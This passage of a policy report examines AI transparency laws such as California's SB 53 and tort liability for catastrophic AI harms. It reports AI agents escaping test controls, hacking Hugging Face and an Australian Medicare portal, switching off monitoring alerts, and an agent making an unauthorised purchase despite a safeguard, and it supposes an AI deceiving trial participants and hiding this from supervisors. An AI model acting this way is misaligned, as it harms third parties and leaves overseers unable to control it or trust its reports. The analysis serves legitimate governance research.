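Legal deadlines may since have prompted developers to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, reports that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Companies had been updating frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the deadlines may explain only some of the new material.

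Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. The state frontier laws don't require companies to disclose most of this. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

### Whether the published claims are true

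In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to test models and protect their weights. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

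The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores measure how much an outsider could check, which was about half for the average company. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the sixteen companies also hardly train models at all. A high score does not prove that a company is safe either, because the researchers relied on the company's own documents.

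xAI is an example of how little a company's own account may settle. In a review of the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that xAI had published its framework and substantially implemented it, according to the company's survey response. In July 2026 the institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company an F. Practices may have changed between the two reviews, and a company can have staff it doesn't talk about. Only someone with access to the company could find out.

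The July 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The index used evidence up to 3 June, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI assured the public it ran tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on this, but according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

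That admission concerns the first step more than the second. A company that doesn't monitor its agents can't report what they do, however honest it is. In October OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer whose agents can do this could unknowingly publish a false report.

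### SB 53 since January 2026

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. ARI adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

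About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI released the model on 5 February and wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution.

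The dispute was over whether those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work with a high degree of autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already ranked first in tests of autonomous work. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, describing the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

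The third step worked well in this case. OpenAI had published its rules and its assessment of the model, and a small group of outsiders compared them within days. SB 53 made the discrepancy a possible violation as well as an embarrassment. But the attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by mid-November. OpenAI had written the disputed rule, so it could benefit from the rule's ambiguity.

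California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a violation of SB 53 might support the first claim. However, the article describes allegations of misleading statements and unauthorised access to other systems, which the state could have brought without SB 53.

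The state is asking each defendant for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities in the case would owe $200,000. A court could count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests models, which would probably cost it much more.

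OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In August the company had asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives a rough comparison of company practices before and after SB 53 took effect. The table shows overall scores from the 2025 and July 2026 editions, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

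| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The average score for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. This doesn't mean SB 53 made them worse, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and several of the companies are foreign and may fall outside the law. The grades are also the opinions of a small panel chosen by the institute, which campaigns for strict regulation. Still, the scores show no general improvement in the law's first five months. Only Meta's score rose, after it published a more detailed framework.

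### How two intrusions by OpenAI's agents became known

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the company's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

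In June, an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal for health statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government |
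| Time from access to OpenAI's knowledge | 7–9 days | About 1–3 months |
| Time from OpenAI's knowledge to disclosure | 1 day | 10–40 days |

The main difference was the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company that noticed the attack and published what it knew, which gave OpenAI a reason to search its own records. OpenAI seems to have had no such reason in the Australian case until much later.

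A reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI find either intrusion sooner. California's 15 days run from the developer's discovery of an incident, so a company that doesn't look closely at its agents' activity can take months to discover one without missing the deadline. A deadline could shorten the delay between discovery and reporting. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government, while New York will require developers to report to its own officials within 72 hours from January 2027.

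Transparency law compelled little of what the public knows about these incidents:

- SB 53 places no duty on a victim, so it did not compel Hugging Face's disclosure.
- OpenAI's announcement of 21 July went further than the act, which at most required a confidential report to a state office. Even that duty is uncertain, because the act covers few incidents without injuries.
- SB 53 did not compel the report to Australia either, though other laws may have.
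- OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that this followed a review of its models' behaviour. NPR describes such disclosures as voluntary.

The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from an investigation. OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office, and NPR reports that it is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Not all of these cases are cyberattacks.

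Even an investigator with legal powers may get limited answers. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's later complaint says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said the lawsuit could produce a fuller account, because each side has to give the other evidence before trial (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). A settlement could prevent that.

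Publicity had consequences for OpenAI. A coalition of states demanded more information, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress introduced bills, and California sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

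These promises are weak evidence that disclosure changes conduct, because a company whose agents have hacked a third party has reasons to improve its containment even if nobody else finds out. OpenAI's broader review of its models' activity is slightly stronger evidence, since the company was by then under public scrutiny and the review found incidents that outsiders might never have noticed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

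In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of a model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

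SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it lets developers change their frameworks if they publish and justify the changes. The pledge therefore bound Anthropic only until the company decided to withdraw it. The law would have mattered more if Anthropic had kept the pledge in its framework and secretly ignored it, because that could have led to a penalty.

Publication made the withdrawal visible. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitments on pausing. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, and its overall score barely changed. The reviewers also gave it credit for other things, including a commitment to third-party audits, but dropping its most demanding promise still did very little damage to its standing on this scorecard.

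According to the July index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Competition makes such a pledge hard to keep. A law that made these pledges permanent would bind only the companies that had made them, and would give other companies good reason never to make one.

### Evidence from restaurants, water suppliers and factories

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

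Later research overturned the health result. Daniel Ho, the law professor who commented on the OpenAI lawsuit, re-examined it with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other counties in the region had the same fall in illness without changing how they graded restaurants.

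Water suppliers provide stronger evidence. A 1996 federal law required them to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of safety standards, and larger suppliers had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30–44% and the more severe health violations by 40–57%. Customers can rarely change their water supplier, so the pressure to improve probably came from complaints and embarrassment rather than lost sales.

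American factories have to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by more than 40% in the first decade. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that the two did not always match. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also followed an unusual pattern, which suggested that some companies were not estimating their emissions accurately.

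The best-known critics of disclosure laws are the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) they argue that these laws usually fail because lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must explain it clearly, and readers must find it, understand it and use it, all of which are hard to do well. Readers receive far too many disclosures to do this, so they ignore most of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing such laws because they cost the government little and provoke little opposition.

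Their main examples are documents for ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or a medical consent form. A safety framework has expert readers, and the Midas Project's quick response suggests that some of them read it. Their explanation of why disclosure is popular fits AI better than these examples do. Kokotajlo and Ball chose transparency partly because it was likely to win wide support, and it may be easy to support because it requires little of developers.

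### What carries over to AI

Public inspectors grade restaurants, and a water violation means that a supplier broke a specific legal standard. A developer under SB 53 chooses its own tests and thresholds and reports on itself, so it most resembles the factories, whose figures were the least reliable. This suggests that Illinois's annual audits will do more than California's self-reporting, although the auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own framework.

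Customers are also likely to put less pressure on AI companies than diners put on restaurants. A diner who ignores a bad grade may get ill, but Hugging Face's loss did not directly hurt the people who use ChatGPT. If AI mainly endangers people who don't use it, the most important readers of disclosures are officials, courts and journalists. But journalists cannot see confidential incident reports, and SB 53 gives the officials who receive them little power to act.

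To find out whether disclosure changes conduct, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on what developers publish. For example, an auditor with access to internal records could count how often a model crossed the company's own danger threshold and how often the company then delayed or restricted it. If restrictions became more common after a disclosure law took effect, but not at similar companies the law didn't cover, disclosure would be a likely cause. The Illinois audits could provide some of this information from 2028. But with perhaps a dozen companies to compare, one company's change of policy could alter the result.

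Researchers could also record who discovers each intrusion first. The total number of reports is a poor measure of disclosure's effect because it rises both when containment gets worse and when monitoring gets better. Suppose developers under a disclosure law found eight of the first 20 known intrusions before the victims did, and 18 of the next 20. Their monitoring would have improved, and the law would deserve some credit if companies it didn't cover had not improved as much. If reports grew longer every year but victims still discovered most intrusions first, the evidence would favor those who worry that disclosure creates false assurance.

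## Whether liability can deter harms larger than the company

Liability makes a developer careful only if the developer expects to pay. The pharmacy's customer might win $100,000, which either company could afford. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the threat of a lawsuit would then be too weak a deterrent, however strict the law. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

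### A company can lose only what it owns

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an accident has probability p and would cause a loss of L. Society's expected loss is p × L. A company with assets of A can't pay more than A, so its expected liability is

p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets is considering a safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. If it costs $300 million, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

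The real gap is probably wider, because much of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster would wipe out many of them. Victims of a company valued at $1 trillion would therefore collect far less than that.

The company also has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. A safeguard that turned a $10 trillion disaster into a $2 trillion one would save it nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. One reader of Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* commented that the prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company like Facebook well enough. That prospect would deter some carelessness, since managers care about their jobs, reputations and lives, but it can't make them treat a $10 trillion disaster as ten times worse than a $1 trillion one.

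### Why negligence may work better than strict liability near bankruptcy

People who fear catastrophe tend to prefer strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) argues that it would give frontier developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". Shavell's analysis suggests that this incentive is weakest for the largest harms, and that a negligence rule can sometimes deter harm better.

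Suppose the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 5 in 10,000 without the $300 million safeguard and 4 in 10,000 with it. Under strict liability, the developer pays after a disaster whether or not it bought the safeguard, so buying it reduces the developer's expected payment by only $100 million. Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Without the safeguard, it has a 5 in 10,000 chance of paying $1 trillion, an expected payment of $500 million. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer buys it.

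Ramakrishnan also concludes that strict liability probably gives worse incentives than negligence when a company might become insolvent. But negligence's advantage depends on how courts treat causation. If victims must show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the disaster, the developer escapes liability in the 4 cases out of 5 where it would not have. The developer's expected liability falls to $100 million, and it again refuses to buy the safeguard.

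Courts must also know which safeguard was missing. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says this will be hard to prove while nobody knows how to build reliably safe systems. He adds that in negligence cases, courts consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Courts are similarly unlikely to decide that a developer should not have built a certain kind of model at all.

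### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would make them pay through punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation for the harm it caused. If a model caused a small accident that suggested it could have caused a disaster, the developer would also pay for the risk of the disaster.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion,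 so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that courts could never make the developer pay for, because it would bankrupt the company or destroy the legal system.
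- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts could make the developer pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

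The last fraction directs more money to the most informative accidents. Suppose half of a model's expected harm comes from deception, which scores 1, and half from ordinary mistakes, which score 0.2. The average score is 0.6. For each dollar of injury, a victim of deception would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of a mistake.

Now suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that would cost one victim $50 million. Before anyone knows whether the accident will happen, CT is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. If it happens, CP is $50 million, which is 100 times CT. If EP equals EA, the punitive award is 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion. The developer has a 1% chance of paying this award, so its expected payment is $10 million, which equals the expected cost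 of the catastrophe.

However, Weil defines CT as expected harm but later in the same post says that estimating it is a matter of how much harm the system "has actually done". Under the second definition, CT is $50 million and the award is only $10 million, so the developer's expected payment would be $100,000, or 1% of the intended amount. His clinical-trial example also uses the second definition, because it doesn't adjust the $2 billion for the chance that the trial would go well. A legislature adopting the formula would need to use expected harm.

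Basing the punitive award on expected harm also gives the developer less reason to prevent only the small accidents. If the developer halved the chance of the smaller accident to 0.5% and left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award would double to $2 billion, so the developer's expected punitive payment would stay at $10 million.

But the developer must be able to pay the award. If the chance of a near miss is q, the award must be N ÷ q for the developer's expected payment to equal N. That award exceeds the company's assets, A, when q is less than N ÷ A. If A is $1 trillion and N is $10 million, the company can pay only if the chance of a near miss is at least 1 in 100,000.

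Extinction is a much harder case. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so 8 billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. A $1 trillion company could pay the full award for that risk only if the near miss had a probability of at least 8%. If the chance of extinction were above 1 in 80,000, the company couldn't pay the full award even if a near miss were certain. The proposal would therefore work least well if the people with the highest estimates of the risk from a single model are right.

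### Who estimates the probabilities

Juries would have to estimate N after hearing experts from both sides. Weil thinks large errors are tolerable as long as juries don't consistently guess too high or too low, because a developer's decisions depend on the average payment it expects. Juries would also know more than a regulator judging the model before release, because they would have seen how the model failed.

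Weil suggests that evaluators study particular routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that a model could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. If these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the route contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000. The sum over the routes studied is a minimum for the total risk, because evaluators may miss others. They would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time, without raising it because an accident later occurred.

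Risks this small are difficult to measure. Three million independent tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in a million. A model may also behave differently outside a test.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts' estimates would be improvised and vary so widely that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. To leave juries less discretion, the economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula based on a checklist of warning signs, such as whether a system improved itself. Weil replied in the AXRP interview that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement.

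The camps would disagree about the estimates too. A court could avoid that dispute under strict liability alone, but not under Weil's punitive damages. An expert who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would reject any number the jury was offered. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. That is a good reply to someone who prefers licences, but a weaker one to someone who wants only disclosure, because disclosure may be worth having under almost any forecast.

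The formula would also add to developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves, because an alarming test result could raise N. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their risks. Weil's definition of N helps somewhat, since it includes information a developer "reasonably should have had." But a plaintiff may struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

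### Whether small accidents come before large ones

The proposal depends on developers expecting near misses, but it can work without an accident happening. A developer that fears a $1 billion award may prevent both the accident that would lead to the award and the catastrophe.

Weil expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves early. A system might care only about finishing its clinical trial and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another might try to take over computers before it was capable enough to succeed. He accepts that other policies will be necessary if near misses are unlikely.

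A near miss must also lead to a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard against such purchases. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases. Nobody is likely to sue over so small a loss unless the law offers a large punitive award for the risk. The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger candidate for a lawsuit, but the company did not plan to sue.

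### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also limited their size under the Constitution's due process guarantee. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. In Weil's clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A multiple of nine would allow $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay.

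An older case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more favourable to large punitive awards. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. That would exclude most of the potential harm from an AI catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be plaintiffs in the case.

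Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his proposal. He notes that they did not adopt a similar argument from Shavell and another leading scholar, Mitchell Polinsky, who wanted punitive damages to make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability. He thinks the proposal has a better chance in a legislature, which could abolish the recklessness requirement by statute and warn companies in advance. That might meet part of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. But a statute can't override the Constitution, so the Court could still reduce the awards.

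### Optimistic developers and foreign ones

A developer that considers catastrophe impossible won't expect to pay for near misses. Weil mentions Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who would not worry much about such awards. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model until it had persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough money to insure itself. He still presents this as central to his plan, together with strict liability and punitive damages, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk.

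An insurer is likely to be more cautious than an optimistic founder, but its losses are limited too. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $20 trillion. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless legislators changed that rule, an insurer would have little reason to charge for the punitive awards for near misses that Weil relies on.

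Liability can be harder to enforce against foreign developers. An American court can seize a Chinese company's property in the United States, but a company with no property there could ignore the judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible. Liability would also do little if a government took over AI development.

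Courts also can't easily deal with competition between developers. Suppose one company publishes a model's weights, rivals learn from them, and a third company rushes out an unsafe model to stay ahead. Weil writes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that holding the first company liable for the results of such a race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

### What nuclear insurance has achieved

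The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known American scheme for harms too large for one company to pay for. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear plant, so Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the $560 million total.

Industry money has since replaced most of the government coverage. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available. Victims depend on Congress for anything above that.

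The scheme has paid out little. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial plant, cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal expenses. No accident has required the shared contributions. This record is weak evidence about deterrence, because federal regulators also license and inspect the plants.

The cap is low compared with the cost of a major disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, couldn't pay that much and survived only with government support.

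Trout criticises how the American government priced its cover. The fee was a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely. The shared contributions give operators a better incentive, since an accident at one plant costs all of them money.

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed a similar scheme for AI. They noted that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. Weil rejects such a scheme for another reason. Engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, so regulators could control the risk that the Act took away from the operators. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to keep bearing the risk.

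### Private cover and pooled funds for AI

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once.

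Some insurers sell cover for smaller AI failures. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, mentions policies for losses from chatbot errors, which have identifiable victims and measurable costs. For rarer and larger harms, Tran expects governments may have to act as insurers of last resort, as they do for nuclear accidents. Spending public money this way is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, because the public benefits of a private company's model are less clear.

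The amounts of insurance available are small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Weil puts the upper limit of existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, but assumes in his paper that companies could insure harms of up to $1 trillion.

Developers could instead insure one another. An article on the website of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) proposes that when a company can't pay for a disaster, its competitors should cover the rest. Each would pay according to its risk, based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue. A Lawfare article by the same author argues that government rules can't keep up with frontier AI, partly because a new kind of model may become dangerous while still too small for the rules to cover.

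Suppose four developers each have $1 trillion in assets and would all lose everything in the $10 trillion disaster. The $300 million safeguard is then worth $100 million to each of them, or $400 million together, so they could profitably share its cost. If one company were careless, the other three would also have a reason to monitor it, but they would need access to its systems, and competition law might restrict what they could agree on. The group would still refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard worth $1 billion to society.

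Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run. The payment doesn't depend on a near miss or on the company's survival after a disaster. To set the fees, officials would survey experts, including the developers, about the risk and use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. They earn more if their estimate is more common than people predicted. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so officials could ignore a company's own answers when calculating its fee.

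If the survey put the risk of the $10 trillion disaster at 5 in 10,000, the fee would be $5 billion. The $300 million safeguard would cut the fee by $1 billion if the experts recognised the improvement. If the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, which is the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fees. The scheme also can't compensate anyone for extinction, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against that too.

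### Evidence from oil wells, factories and medical implants

No study has measured whether liability makes frontier AI developers safer. But economists have studied other industries where companies could also use bankruptcy to avoid paying damages, which they call the judgment-proof problem.

Abandoned oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater, and a small company may go bankrupt before sealing its wells. From late 2001, Texas required producers to buy bonds, under which an insurer pays the state if the producer doesn't clean up. Most bonds were for $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower used state records to compare producers before and after the change. A working version of the paper found that about 6% of producers left the market at once, mainly small companies with poor environmental records. The smallest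 80% of the remaining producers cut oil production by about 4% on average. Pollution problems fell sharply, and larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

This is good evidence that small companies take more care when they can't avoid paying for the harm they cause. It also supports Weil's belief that insurers can restrain reckless companies. But insurers could price the risk in Texas because the state has thousands of wells and a long record of what sealing them costs. They have no such record for AI catastrophes.

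Large companies respond to limits on liability too. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5–9% compared with others, apparently because the companies spent less on reducing pollution. The emissions figures come from factories' own reports, which are not always accurate. A developer might train its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, so a liability law should also reach the parent.

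Liability can also discourage useful work. In the late 1980s, patients began to suffer serious injuries from jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many of the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices.

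Because of the judgment-proof problem, plaintiffs here sued a richer company instead, though it had little control over the product. If a small AI company caused a disaster, victims might likewise sue the company that supplied its model, chips or data centre. Those suppliers might then refuse to serve small companies.

Not all liability slows innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that companies with higher liability costs generally spent more on research, except where the costs were very high. Moderate liability may encourage companies to design safer products, but they give up trying when liability is extreme.

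Part of the dispute over strict liability concerns benefits a developer can't charge for. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion, give other people $3 billion of benefits and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so withhold the model. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, which lets a court consider the benefits. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise useful AI directly, which works only if officials can tell which models deserve the money.

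Strict liability would also leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of insuring themselves against injury by more than the added safety was worth to them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that this increase could be large.

### Which harms liability can deter

The table applies these arguments to a developer with $1 trillion in assets.

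| Harm | Could the developer pay? | Likely effect of liability |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's bad advice injures one person | Yes | Strong, if victims can prove their cases |
| An agent breaks into a company and does $500 million of damage | Yes | Strong, if the victim sues |
| A cyberattack costs $100 billion | Probably, but a smaller developer could not | Strong for rich developers; small ones would need insurance |
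| A $10 trillion disaster, with likely near misses | No | Weak now; stronger with near-miss awards or a shared fund |
| A $10 trillion disaster without near misses | No | Weak; fees or safety rules would have to do most of the work |
| Human extinction | No | Almost none, except through near misses and shared safeguards |
| Election disinformation, or a race that makes rivals careless | Usually no one has a legal claim | Very little |

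The boundary between the third and fourth rows depends partly on what insurers will cover. Weil would treat harms above $10 billion as uninsurable until a developer proved otherwise. If an insurer sold a $100 billion policy, courts could handle harms up to that amount through ordinary compensation. If more insurers excluded AI from their policies, the boundary would be lower.

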